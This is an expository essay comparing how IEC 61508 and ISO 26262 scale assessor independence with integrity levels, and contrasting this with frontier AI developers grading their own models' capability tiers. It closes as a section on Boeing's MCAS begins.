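# Assessor independence in functional safety standards and self-assessed capability tiers in frontier AI

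## Integrity levels, capability tiers and the people who check them

Functional safety standards cover the electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people from harm. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adapts it to road vehicles. Under both, engineers grade how dependable a protective system has to be, and the higher the grade, the more independent of the makers its assessor must be. Frontier developers, which build general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art, also grade their models by how much harm a model could do or help someone do. For the most part, the developers themselves define the grades, assign models to them, and judge whether the matching safeguards are in place.

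The December 1997 text of the first part of IEC 61508 (IEC, 1997) requires an independent organisation to assess a protection system built to safety integrity level 4, the standard's highest grade. A separate department of the manufacturer is not enough, even if its staff took no part in the design, though a sufficiently separate organisation inside the same company can qualify. The current edition keeps the principle. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), written by a consultant at an assessment company, warns that arrangements acceptable at level 2 do not automatically pass at level 3. By contrast, when a frontier AI developer trains a model that may be able to help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer's own staff in most cases define "help", choose the tests and decide whether the model meets the definition, which determines the safeguards it needs.

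### What a safety function is

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on an electrical, electronic or programmable system working correctly when needed. IEC (2004), a basic guide to the standard, gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A sensor that cuts the power before the windings get too hot is functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because no system has to detect the heat or respond to it.

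In *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text, Lundteigen (2026) gives the example of software that must shut down a chemical reactor when the pressure is too high. A transmitter measures the pressure and sends the reading to a safety controller. If the reading passes the limit, the controller sends a trip command, and an output module drives the emergency shutdown valve to its safe position. The whole chain, from transmitter to valve, carries out one safety function. The reactor and its everyday control system are not part of that chain. IEC 61508 calls what needs protecting the "equipment under control", and analysts study its hazards before they add any safety system.

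A hazard analysis determines what a safety function must do, and a risk assessment determines how certain it must be that the function will do it. In the 2004 guide, IEC derives both requirements for a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. The required certainty depends on the possible injury, which might be a bruise or an amputated hand, and on how often people lift the cover. In this example, the function requires safety integrity level 2.

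### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is IEC 61508's grade, from 1 to 4, for how dependable a safety function must be. For a function that has to act less than once a year on average, such as most emergency shutdowns, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails when something calls on it. Lundteigen gives these bands:

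| Level | Probability of failure on demand | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | one failure in 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | one failure in 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

The arithmetic behind the bands is short:

rate of hazardous events = rate of demands × PFD

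If the reactor's pressure runs too high about once a year, and the shutdown function has a PFD of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band, the function will fail to stop the excess pressure about once in 200 years. Engineers rate functions that act more often, or continuously, by dangerous failures per hour, and for these SIL 4 means fewer than one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours. Engineers treat a PFD below the SIL 4 band as unrealistic and redesign the plant instead. Some industries rule out SIL 4 for the same reason, but railway signalling relies on it.

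These numbers describe hardware that wears out or breaks at random fairly well, but they describe systematic faults poorly. A systematic fault, such as a mistake in the specification or the software, produces the same failure every time the conditions for it arise. The level therefore also sets how rigorously the engineers must work. Lundteigen reproduces one of the standard's tables, in which documentation of each development step is mandatory at every level, but with low effectiveness at SIL 1 and 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Whether the engineers were rigorous enough is a matter of judgement that failure statistics cannot settle.

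A SIL applies to a function, and only loosely to a device. If the same controller serves a SIL 1 function and a SIL 3 function, the whole system has to meet the requirements for SIL 3 unless the two functions are sufficiently independent.

### Automotive safety integrity levels

To assign a grade under ISO 26262, analysts instead consider the driving situations in which a hazard could arise and rate the severity of the harm, the probability of the situation (exposure) and the likelihood that the driver or someone nearby can avoid the harm (controllability). A table in the standard converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Hazards below A are labelled QM, for quality management, and the standard adds no safety requirements for them. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the third part of the second edition, places this hazard analysis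 and risk assessment in the concept phase, before detailed design.

Ratings are intuitive at the ends of the scale but less so in the middle. In *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?*, from the car-parts supplier Aptiv, a speedometer that shows zero from the moment the driver sets off could rate QM, because the driver notices and can drive with care, while brakes that fail at high speed could rate ASIL D. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a report for the US road safety regulator on the standard's first edition, considers a driver who leaves a highway by a tightly curved ramp with adaptive cruise control still on. The radar may not see far enough round the bend, and the car may run into the one ahead. The hazard gets the top severity rating, but drivers are seldom in this situation and the rating method treats the loss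 of a driver aid as easy to control, so the overall rating is QM. Two of the three inputs to an ASIL can thus lower the rating of a severe hazard. The final grade takes the worst case over all driving situations and may be higher, but Van Eikema Hommes found it unclear what evidence supported the controllability rating.

### Capability thresholds and capability tiers

Frontier AI developers grade models by their capabilities. A capability threshold is a stated ability beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, for example, set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A capability tier is the class a model falls into based on the thresholds it has reached, and a tier determination is the decision about whether a model belongs in a given tier. Some developers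 set a single threshold in each area of risk, while others use several levels, such as Microsoft's low, medium, high and critical.

Developers set out their thresholds, and the safeguards each one requires, in a published policy called a frontier safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, and nine of the policies contained capability thresholds. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

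The frameworks differ a good deal, but they usually start with a threat model, a plausible path by which a model could lead to catastrophe. The developer identifies the capabilities a model would need to make that path possible and sets them as a threshold. It then tests its models, trying to draw out everything they can do, since a less thorough test would understate the danger. If a model has reached the threshold, the developer has to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft and limit misuse after release. Most of the policies also contain conditions under which the company would halt deployment or development because the safeguards were not ready.

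### Why a tier is not an integrity level

Integrity levels and capability tiers both run from low to high and bring heavier obligations at the top, but they measure different things. An integrity level sets how reliable a protective function must be. A SIL 4 shutdown function on a chemical reactor, for example, must fail less than once in ten thousand demands. The level does not directly measure how dangerous the reactor is, because a very dangerous reactor with several other layers of protection may need only a SIL 1 valve. A capability tier describes what a model could do, and hence the safeguards it needs, so its equivalent in the chemical plant would be a description of the reactor.

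Google DeepMind's thresholds, as quoted by METR, are levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", much as a reactor's hazard analysis leaves out the safety systems. Safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and security around the weights, are the counterpart of the shutdown valve, and a grade comparable to a SIL would have to apply to them. The frameworks tie safeguards to tiers, but usually in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's policy calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no band of permitted failure rates like the ones in the table above.

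ASIL is somewhat closer to a capability tier because it starts from a hazard. It is still a requirement, though, because the grade is assigned to the safety goal for that hazard, and engineers must build to it. A lesser-known scale in IEC 61508 also resembles a capability tier. It grades consequences from minor injury to very many deaths, and the standard also uses it to set how independent the assessor must be.

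Someone has to check whether a frontier model is in the right tier and whether its safeguards are dependable enough for that tier. These are separate judgements, and a developer could submit one to outsiders and keep the other in-house. It would therefore be a mistake to equate the top tier with SIL 4 and assume that the same requirements for assessor independence apply.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the definitions for a third edition of IEC 61508, adds AI as a class of software technology. This does not close the gap, because the subject of the standard is still safety-related systems. The addition concerns AI as a possible component of a protective function, not the hazards of a general-purpose model.

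### Verification, validation and assessment

Safety engineers distinguish several kinds of check that people do not usually separate in everyday language. The 61508 Association's industry guide *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) sets out the standard's definitions, which the reactor's shutdown function can illustrate.

Verification confirms that the output of one phase of work meets the requirements for that phase. An engineer who compares the controller's program with its design is verifying it. Validation confirms that the finished system meets its safety requirements specification in all respects. An engineer who simulates high pressure on the installed system and times the valve is validating it. A functional safety assessment is an independent judgement, based on evidence, of whether functional safety has been achieved, and it extends to the requirements themselves. If the specification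 allows the valve ten seconds and the reactor can burst in six, the system will pass verification and validation, and the assessor ought to reject it. (A functional safety audit is narrower: it examines whether people followed the planned procedures, and its findings feed the assessment.)

Such errors are common. The 61508 Association reports that assessors often find the specification incomplete, and that the required speed of response is a typical omission. It also cites research by British regulators that traced almost half of serious incidents to specification errors.

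Under the 1997 text, assessors must have access to everyone involved and to all relevant information and equipment. They must carry out an assessment before the hazards are present, and they end by recommending acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. In the process industry, according to Lundteigen, one or two people typically prepare for a few days, spend a day or two on site, and spot-check the main documents. The result therefore depends heavily on what the assessor thinks to ask and on the assessor's willingness to deliver an unwelcome answer. Intertek says independence is meant to protect against self-confirmation bias as well as technical error.

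The distinctions between testing, validation and assessment are also useful for frontier models. Running a set of biology questions on a model is a test, and the score is evidence. Trying to break through the finished safeguards resembles validation. An assessment in the IEC 61508 sense also requires asking whether the threshold is in the right place, whether the tests could have missed the capability, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. An outside laboratory that only runs the developer's chosen tests and returns the scores has not carried out such an assessment.

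### First, second and third parties

Separate terms describe who does the checking. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for these terms, defines three types of checking by the checker's relation to the thing being checked. In first-party checking, the person or organisation that provides the thing examines it. In second-party checking, the examiner has a user's interest in it, as a purchaser does. In third-party checking, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the thing.

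An outside consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work, and so is an investor. On that reading, a cloud company that owns shares in a frontier developer and tests its models is a first party, even if it is also a customer. Regulators who enforce consumer product law are among the examples of second parties, because they represent users' interests.

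ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An independent assessor may still not be impartial, for example because it hopes the developer will hire it again.

These labels do not correspond to the degrees of independence in IEC 61508. A separate department of the manufacturer is a first party even if it had no part in the design, and so is the separately managed in-house organisation that the 1997 text accepts at SIL 4. A company can therefore meet the highest degree without involving a third party.

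## How IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 match the assessor to the integrity level

IEC 61508's rules for assessors are in clause 8 of Part 1. The clause takes up three pages of the 1997 text, mostly on how an assessment must proceed. The last few paragraphs and two tables cover independence, and IEC kept both tables in the current 2010 edition.

### From appointment to recommendation

Clause 8 of IEC 61508 requires that one or more people be appointed to judge the system's functional safety. The 1997 text does not specify who appoints them. These assessors have a right of access to people, information and equipment, so an assessor of a reactor's shutdown function can question the programmer as well as read the program. The assessment also covers design tools, because a faulty compiler could introduce a fault into a correct program. Assessors should examine the compiler as closely as its possible effect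 on safety warrants.

Assessors may carry out an assessment after each phase or after several, but at least one must take place before the hazards are present. For a reactor, that means before startup. Each new assessment also covers the previous one's recommendations and how far the engineers acted on them.

IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industries, sets out five stages of functional safety assessment. According to the 61508 Association, the first covers the hazard analysis, the allocation of SILs and the requirements specification, the second covers the design, and the third covers the installed system, including its validation and the arrangements for testing and maintaining it. The last two cover systems already in service. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from a maker of control systems that also sells assessments, gives the third stage as the minimum.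 The association and Yokogawa agree that the plant's owner or operator is responsible for ensuring the assessments happen, even if a contractor organises them.

Before the assessment starts, a plan must state who the assessors are, their competence and independence, what they will examine, and what resources they will have. Both the assessors and the managers responsible for functional safety in the phases under assessment must approve the plan. Assessors can therefore object at the outset if, for example, the plan leaves out the software. Managers can also withhold approval if they consider the plan too broad, and clause 8 has no procedure for settling the disagreement.

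Competence is a separate requirement from independence, since an independent assessor is of little use if they cannot follow the design. An annex to the 1997 text advises companies to judge competence more strictly as the consequences of failure, the SIL and the novelty of the design increase.

The assessors' final verdict (acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection) is only a recommendation. Clause 8 gives them no power to stop a plant from starting and does not prescribe what managers must do after a rejection. The pressure on managers comes from the owner's legal liability. The 61508 Association treats an assessment as feedback to senior management and as evidence that the owner took reasonable care, and it notes that most developed countries punish negligent owners severely. A manager who starts a plant against the assessor's advice creates a written record that a regulator could use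 later.

### Independent person, department and organisation

In the fourth part of the standard, IEC (1997) defines three degrees of independence:

- An independent person is separate from the activities in the phase under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them.
- An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for those activities.
- An independent organisation is separate from the organisations responsible for those activities "by management and other resources".

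An independent person can work in the same department as the designers, under the same manager and on the same budget. An assessor from an independent department works outside the designers' department, but both departments may report to the same director. Only the definition of an independent organisation mentions management and resources.

All three definitions refer to a specific phase of the system's life, so an engineer who wrote the hazard analysis could count as an independent person when the software is assessed, as long as they did no work on the software. That engineer would know the hazards well but might be slow to notice that the software reproduces a mistake in the analysis. The definitions also describe only the assessor's place in the organisation, not who pays the assessor or whether the assessor hopes for more work.

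### The table for safety integrity levels

Table 5 of the standard sets the minimum degree of independence for each SIL. It applies to the phases in which engineers design and build the safety system, including its software. (A companion table covers the other phases and uses the consequences of failure instead of the SIL.) In the notation of the 2010 edition, it looks like this:

| Minimum level of independence | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
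|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | X | X1 | Y | Y |
| Independent department | | X2 | X1 | Y |
| Independent organisation | | | X2 | X |

X marks the minimum degree of independence and Y marks an insufficient degree. Where a column contains X1 and X2, one of the two is the minimum, depending on the circumstances. At SIL 2 the minimum is an independent person or department, and at SIL 3 it is an independent department or organisation. A blank cell sets no requirement, so a company may use an outside organisation at SIL 1. When one system carries out several safety functions, the function with the highest SIL determines the column.

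The table in the 1997 text has the same pattern, but it uses HR ("highly recommended") where the 2010 edition uses X, and NR ("not recommended") where the 2010 edition uses Y. The 2010 labels sound firmer. The 2010 edition also applies the columns to systematic capability, which grades confidence that a component is free enough of systematic faults for use at a given SIL. Component makers can therefore use the same scale as the builders of complete systems.

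Under the 1997 text, only one of the paired entries applies in a given case, and if the circumstances call for an independent organisation, the department's entry changes to "not recommended". Companies can easily misread the pair. Yokogawa's commentary on the table says that an independent department can assess a SIL 3 function but that an organisation is preferable, which makes X2 sound like optional good practice.

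Voting on the first part of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects publication early in 2027. IEC's 2025 draft gives audit its own clause and moves the rules on independence into a mandatory annex, with one table for verification, one for validation, and one for audit and assessment together. The 1997 text left the independence of verification to each industry's standards and to factors such as the project's size and novelty, so the scale will now cover much of the routine checking that used to fall outside it.

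### A SIL 3 function with a new design

Suppose the pressure in a tank would exceed the design limit about once in five years without protection, and the company can tolerate this once in 10,000 years. Lundteigen works out the requirement for such a tank as follows:

required risk reduction = (1/5) ÷ (1/10,000) = 2,000

If a single safety function provides all of this reduction, it may fail on at most one demand in 2,000. That is a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0005, which is in the SIL 3 band.

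If the company builds the function from types of pressure transmitter, controller and valve that it has already installed in dozens of plants, X1 applies and an independent department may assess the work. The company's own safety department would qualify if it had no responsibility for the design.

Now imagine that the engineers drop the transmitter. Instead, new software estimates the pressure from temperature and flow readings, and it runs on a controller that the company has never used. The 1997 text lists five factors that favour the higher degree of independence:

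- lack of experience with a similar design
- greater complexity
- a more novel design
- more novel technology
- a lack of standardised design features

All five are present here, so X2 applies and the minimum rises to an independent organisation.

The SIL has not changed, and the function is still allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, but it is harder to know whether a new design meets this target. In a familiar design, earlier mistakes have had time to surface. With a new one, the assessor has to rely more on the designers' own reasoning, so it matters more that the assessor does not share their assumptions or their manager. The IEC does not state this rationale explicitly, but it fits the list of factors well.

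The factors have no weights or cut-off. If the company kept its usual transmitter and changed only the controller, one or two of the five might apply, and reasonable engineers could disagree about whether that is enough. Unless the industry's standard settles the matter, the company should write down its reasons for choosing one entry over the other. The assessors can challenge the choice because they must approve the assessment plan, which has to state the degree of independence, but the company has already picked those assessors.

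The decision is also much easier to make early. Intertek, which sells independent assessments, reports that many companies notice a lack of independence only late in a project, when the assessors already work within the delivery team and the reporting lines are fixed. In the tank example, the company would know from the day the engineers proposed the design that it was new.

The company could also reach the same level of safety with a less independent assessor. Lundteigen notes that a SIL 2 function with a PFD of 0.01 would be enough if a second protective system of another type, such as a mechanical relief valve, failed no more than one time in 20. The two together would fail with a probability of 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005, as before. This is sound engineering, because a relief valve does not share the software's faults. But the electronic function would now be in the SIL 2 column, where even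 a novel design needs only an independent department. The minimum independence for the software's assessor would drop by one step, even though an explosion would be just as bad and the tank's overall protection would be the same. The companion table limits this effect, because it is based on the consequences of failure and still governs the assessment of the other phases.

### In-house organisations and written reasons

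A note in clause 8 allows an in-house body to count as an independent organisation if it is skilled in risk assessment and the use of safety systems, and is separate in management and other resources from those responsible for the main development. A large engineering group's safety institute could probably qualify if it had its own director and budget, but a safety team that depends on the development director for its budget could not, even in a separate building.

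The note also means that a small company may have to hire outsiders even where the table requires only an independent person or department. For example, if all six engineers at a firm have worked on the same controller, none of them is separate from the activities being assessed.

IEC has used this note to answer whether the degrees of independence create a need for third-party certification. Its answer, which Omron reproduces on the support page *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, is that this depends on how the company is organised and what expertise it has. IEC does not certify products or attest that they conform to the standard, but independent certification bodies do so as a service.

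Under the 1997 text, a company can also use a lower degree of independence than the recommended minimum, but it should explain its reasons in detail. The same applies to a degree marked "not recommended", so a company could in principle let an independent department assess a SIL 4 function if it explained why. This is hard to reconcile with the sentence that introduces the tables, which makes the minimum levels mandatory. The text does not require anyone outside the company to agree with the reasons, which are useful mainly because a later assessor, customer or regulator can read them.

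### Adaptations for particular industries

The minimum levels of independence in IEC 61508 apply unless an international standard for the industry provides otherwise, and industry standards vary. The 61508 Association notes that IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, two simpler standards for machinery, do not explicitly require a functional safety assessment. Managers in charge of dangerous machines then need another way to check that the risks are under control.

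Mining guidance in the United States went further on independent assessment than the machinery sector did. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) worked with the Mine Safety and Health Administration to develop *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (2003), a nine-part series of recommendations for processor-controlled mining equipment. The fifth part, by Sammarco and Fries (2003), is entirely about independent functional safety assessment, which IEC 61508 covers in one clause. NIOSH also made the assessment part of a process that covers people and the working environment as well as hardware and software, whereas the 1997 text of IEC 61508 explicitly left out the details of human factors. The series recommends best practices and does not bind manufacturers in the way that a regulation would.

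### ISO 26262's grades from I0 to I3

For road vehicles, ISO replaced the scale with a new one. ISO 26262 calls its independent checks confirmation measures. They include audits and assessments, much as in IEC 61508, and also confirmation reviews, each of which examines a single document or other product of the work. Omnex's *ISO 26262:2018 Overview for Functional Safety Engineers* (2019), a set of training slides, reproduces the grades of independence from the second part of the 2018 edition:

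| Grade | Is the measure mandatory? | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | No, but the company should perform it | A different person from the one who did the work |
| I1 | Yes | A different person |
| I2 | Yes | A person from a different team, who does not report to the same direct superior |
| I3 | Yes | A person from a different department or organisation, independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority |

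Each grade specifies whether the check is required and how independent the checker must be. I0 and I1 differ only in whether the check is required.

The grade depends on the measure and on the highest ASIL among the safety goals of the system. For three of the main measures, Omnex gives these values:

| Highest rating | Safety case review | Audit | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| QM | – | – | – |
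| ASIL A | I0 | – | – |
| ASIL B | I1 | I0 | I0 |
| ASIL C | I2 | I2 | I2 |
| ASIL D | I3 | I3 | I3 |

A dash means that the standard neither requires the measure nor recommends for or against it. The safety case is the company's argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the conditions where people will use it. Omnex describes such arguments as often subjective by nature, which helps explain why someone else must review them from ASIL B upwards, even though an assessment is mandatory only from ASIL C.

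Suppose a supplier develops a brake controller whose worst failure is rated ASIL D. The functional safety assessor must come from a department or organisation that the brake department does not manage or fund and cannot overrule through its release authority. At ASIL C, the assessor could come from another team in the brake department if the two teams had different direct superiors. At ASIL B, the supplier could omit the assessment, though the standard recommends one. Some measures never require I3, the highest level of independence. The review of the functional safety concept, an early document describing how the system will avoid or control failures, requires only I2 even at ASIL D.

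ISO 26262 also lets engineers split a demanding requirement between two sufficiently independent elements and develop each to a lower grade. The standard labels an element B(D) if it is developed to ASIL B as part of a safety goal rated D. The confirmation measures follow the grade in brackets, so splitting the requirement does not reduce the independence required of the people who check the element. In the tank example, by contrast, sharing the risk reduction with a relief valve lowered the minimum independence that IEC 61508 requires of the assessor.

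A functional safety assessment under ISO 26262 ends with a recommendation of acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. ISO 26262 also prescribes what happens next, which clause 8 of the 1997 IEC text does not. After a conditional acceptance, the company should carry out the corrective actions. After a rejection, it must start corrective action and repeat the assessment. The reports on the confirmation measures must be available before the system goes into production. A named person who works for the company must sign the release and be satisfied that there is enough evidence of functional safety.

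### Whether I3 means a third party

I3 requires the assessor to come from a different department or organisation. It does not require an outside body to certify the product, although people sometimes assume it does. A department qualifies if it is independent in management, resources and release authority. A carmaker's central safety department can assess an ASIL D steering system at I3 if the head of steering development does not run that department, control its budget, or decide whether the system goes into production.

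Omnex says that ISO 26262 has no provision for third-party registration or certification and requires a safety case instead. It is easy to assume that the standard requires certification, because carmakers also hold their suppliers to quality management standards, most of which involve certification by an outside agency. A carmaker may also ask for an outside assessment of an ASIL D system, but that obligation would come from the contract rather than the standard.

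Release authority is the most distinctive of the three conditions. A department under pressure to meet a production date has a reason to want a favourable report, and so would an assessor who worked for it. ISO 26262 is more explicit on this point than IEC 61508, whose definition of an independent organisation mentions management and other resources but not release authority.

ISO 26262 is less protective in the planning of the assessment. According to Omnex, the safety manager plans the functional safety assessment, and the project manager may also serve as the safety manager. The assessor at I3 remains independent, but the plan may come from someone who is responsible for delivering the project on time and so has a stake in the outcome. Under clause 8 of IEC 61508, the assessors must at least approve the plan.

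### How the scales compare

SIL and ASIL grades do not convert exactly into one another, but the rules attached to them can be compared.

| | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade | SIL 1 needs an independent person | ASIL A needs no functional safety assessment |
| Highest grade | SIL 4 needs an independent organisation, which may be in-house | ASIL D needs a separate department or organisation |
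| Novel or complex design | Can raise the minimum at SIL 2 and SIL 3 | Does not change the grade in the table |
| Departures | The company should record its reasons (1997 text) | The company needs a rationale, and someone must evaluate it |

The top independence grades in the two standards are similar, although IEC 61508 requires an independent organisation and ISO 26262 accepts an independent department (I3). An IEC "independent department" only has to be separate from the departments that did the work. An I3 department must also have separate management and resources, which are the features that define an independent organisation in IEC 61508. An internal safety body that satisfies one standard's top grade would therefore have a good chance of satisfying the other's. The main difference is that IEC 61508 measures separation from the whole organisation responsible for the work, while ISO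 26262 measures it from the responsible department.

The scales differ more in how they treat novelty. An unusual design requires a more independent assessor under IEC 61508 at SIL 2 or 3, but not under ISO 26262's table at ASIL B or C. The table also gives a carmaker's first steer-by-wire system the same grade of independence as its tenth brake controller if both rate ASIL D, though this matters little because that grade is already the maximum. However, IEC's adjustment leaves more room for bias than ISO's table, because it depends on a company's judgement of its own design, and companies may be inclined to see their designs as less novel than an outsider would.

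ISO 26262 has the better rule for departures from the table. Both standards allow a company to depart from it if the company gives reasons, but under ISO 26262 someone must also have evaluated those reasons before the company can claim compliance, which makes a weak excuse harder to use.

### What the grades rest on

Neither table gives a figure for how many faults an assessor at each grade finds or misses. IEC 61508 sets a numerical target for a SIL 3 shutdown function, but not for the independent department that assesses it. If no one has measured whether an independent organisation catches more errors than an independent department, the required independence could be increasing at the wrong points between SIL 2, 3 and 4. Outsiders might do worse in some cases because they know less about the product.

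The introduction to the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 answers this objection only indirectly and in part. It states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, and it bases the requirements for avoiding and controlling them on "experience and judgement from practical experience gained in industry". Systematic faults are also what an assessor is best placed to find. Engineers who cannot measure how often these faults occur are unlikely to be able to tell what share of them a given type of assessor removes.

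The reply is reasonable, but some measurement is still possible. Researchers could give assessors from inside and outside the company the same design, containing known faults, and count how many each group finds. That would test skill and familiarity. It would be much harder to test whether an assessor will report a serious fault when the launch is two weeks away and the project manager is a colleague, which is where independence ought to help most.

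Requiring more independent assessors at higher integrity levels is easier to defend than the exact level at which each requirement begins. An assessor with a separate manager and budget has less to lose by recommending rejection than one who shares both with the designers, so it makes sense to require this separation when more is at stake. Whether the requirement should begin at SIL 3 or SIL 4, or at ASIL C or D, is a matter of professional convention, and another industry could reasonably choose different thresholds.

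## How the standards check the classification itself

The maker's own analysts usually assign the integrity level, which has to be done before anyone can use either standard's table of independence. If they set the level too low, the engineers build to weaker requirements, and the assessor can also be less independent of the analysts who made the mistake.

### How a low rating weakens its own check

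The more analysts underrate a hazard, the weaker the check on their rating. If a hazard should be rated ASIL D and they rate it D, the functional safety assessment must be at I3, the highest grade of independence. If they rate it B, the assessment is optional and a close colleague can do it. If they rate it QM, the standard does not call for an assessment.

Rating a hazard too high is less of a problem. It brings in a more independent assessor, and it costs the project money, which gives the engineers a reason to question the rating. So even if analysts act in good faith and err equally often in both directions, most of the errors that reach production uncorrected will probably be ratings that are too low.

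ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 both avoid letting a rating determine how independent its own reviewer must be. ISO 26262 requires a high grade of independence whatever the rating, while IEC 61508 bases the requirement on something other than the rating.

### Consequence categories in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 divides the life of a safety system into 16 phases. Table 5, which uses the SIL, applies only to the ninth, the design and building of the system. By then the SIL already exists, because the analysts derive it during the hazard and risk analysis and the allocation of safety requirements. For phases 1 to 8, which include that work, and phases 12 to 16, which run from installation to decommissioning, Table 4 applies instead. In the 1997 text, IEC bases it on the harm that could result:

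| Consequence | Typical meaning | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| A | Minor injury, such as temporary loss of function | Independent person |
| B | Serious permanent injury to one or more people, or one death | Independent person or department |
| C | Several deaths | Independent department or organisation |
| D | Very many deaths | Independent organisation |

At B and C, the choice between the two entries depends on the same factors as in Table 5, such as the novelty of the design. A note to the clause defines the consequences as those that would follow if the safety system failed when needed. This definition leaves out how often the system would be needed, but a SIL depends heavily on that frequency, which is often the hardest number to estimate.

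The pressure tank from the previous section, where the company can tolerate excess pressure once in 10,000 years, illustrates the difference. Suppose that a rupture would kill several workers, and that the analysts underestimate how often the pressure rises:

| Assumed frequency of excess pressure | Required risk reduction | Resulting SIL | Who may assess the design | Who may assess the hazard analysis |
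|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 5 years (correct) | 2,000 | 3 | Department or organisation | Department or organisation |
| Once in 50 years | 200 | 2 | Person or department | Department or organisation |
| Once in 500 years | 20 | 1 | Person | Department or organisation |

The last column stays the same, because a wrong frequency does not change the number of deaths. The analysis that contains the error still goes to an assessor from at least a separate department.

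Some circularity remains, however, because the company also judges the consequences. An analyst who expects one death where several are likely moves the hazard from C to B, which may allow a less independent assessor. Companies must also define the four categories before they use the table, taking account of good practice in their industry, and IEC offers its descriptions only as typical examples. Still, counting the people who work near a tank is easier than estimating how often a rare fault will occur, and an outsider can repeat the count.

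A very low rating could also take the system out of the standard's scope. The 1997 text does not cover an electronic system if that system alone can provide the necessary risk reduction and the required integrity is below SIL 1. If the analysts estimated that excess pressure would occur once in 5,000 years, the risk would need to be reduced by a factor of only 2, and a function that failed on half of all demands would suffice. On a literal reading, the standard would then not apply, and the company would not need an independent assessment of the analysis that led to the exclusion.

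### ISO 26262's review of the hazard analysis

ISO 26262 closes that gap by including QM. The table that Omnex reproduces from the 2018 edition sets the review of the hazard analysis and risk assessment at I3 for every rating. The reviewer has to consider whether the ASIL and QM ratings are correct, and also examines the safety goals. *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, an article on the Chinese engineering site 42HOW, quotes another clause that has reviewers check a document's completeness as well as its correctness. Checking completeness matters because a hazard that the analysts overlooked has no rating to correct.

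One other measure, the review of the impact analysis, requires I3 independence whatever the ASIL. The company does this analysis at the start of a project to determine whether the product is new, a modification of an existing one, or an existing one in a changed environment. For a modification, it can use the result to justify omitting or changing some safety activities. Calling a new product a modification could therefore reduce the work, much as a low ASIL could, so an independent reviewer checks that judgement too.

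Consider an electric power steering system with a fault that makes the motor turn the wheel by itself at motorway speed. The correct rating is ASIL D. The analysts, however, rely on trials in a car park, where drivers held the wheel without difficulty. They rate the fault as easy to control, and it comes out as QM. If none of the system's other hazards rates higher, the confirmation measures change as follows:

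| What the independent person examines | At ASIL D | At QM |
|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | I3 | I3 |
| Hazard analysis and risk assessment | I3 | I3 |
| Safety plan | I3 | – |
| Functional safety concept | I2 | – |
| Technical safety concept | I2 | – |
| Integration and test strategy | I3 | – |
| Safety validation specification | I1 | – |
| Safety analyses and dependent failure analyses | I3 | – |
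| Safety case | I3 | – |
| Processes (functional safety audit) | I3 | – |
| Achieved safety (functional safety assessment) | I3 | – |

Nine of the eleven measures no longer apply. The review of the impact analysis still does, but it concerns whether the steering system is new or modified, and a reviewer could approve the analysis without looking at the rating. Only the other remaining measure, the review of the hazard analysis, is likely to expose the mistake. A reviewer whom the head of steering does not manage or fund can ask how fast the cars were going in the trials. Once the analysts correct the rating to D, the other nine measures apply again.

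The mistake would do less damage in a system that also had a hazard correctly rated D. The grades follow the system's highest ASIL, so the full set of measures would still apply and the final assessor could still catch the error. The review of the hazard analysis therefore matters most for products in which every hazard has been rated low.

Even trivial products need an I3 reviewer. Companies may object to this, but the work is limited because at QM the reviewer examines the hazard analysis and the impact analysis and does not have to follow the whole development. A more serious worry is that a reviewer who has approved a hundred correct QM ratings may skim the next one. ISO specifies where the reviewer sits in the organisation, but this does not guarantee a careful review. The evidence behind a controllability rating can also be hard to identify, as Van Eikema Hommes found.

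### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Commercial aviation's rules are separate from IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, but they also require manufacturers to classify failures by severity. After two crashes killed 346 people, several official inquiries examined Boeing's classification of one piece of software.

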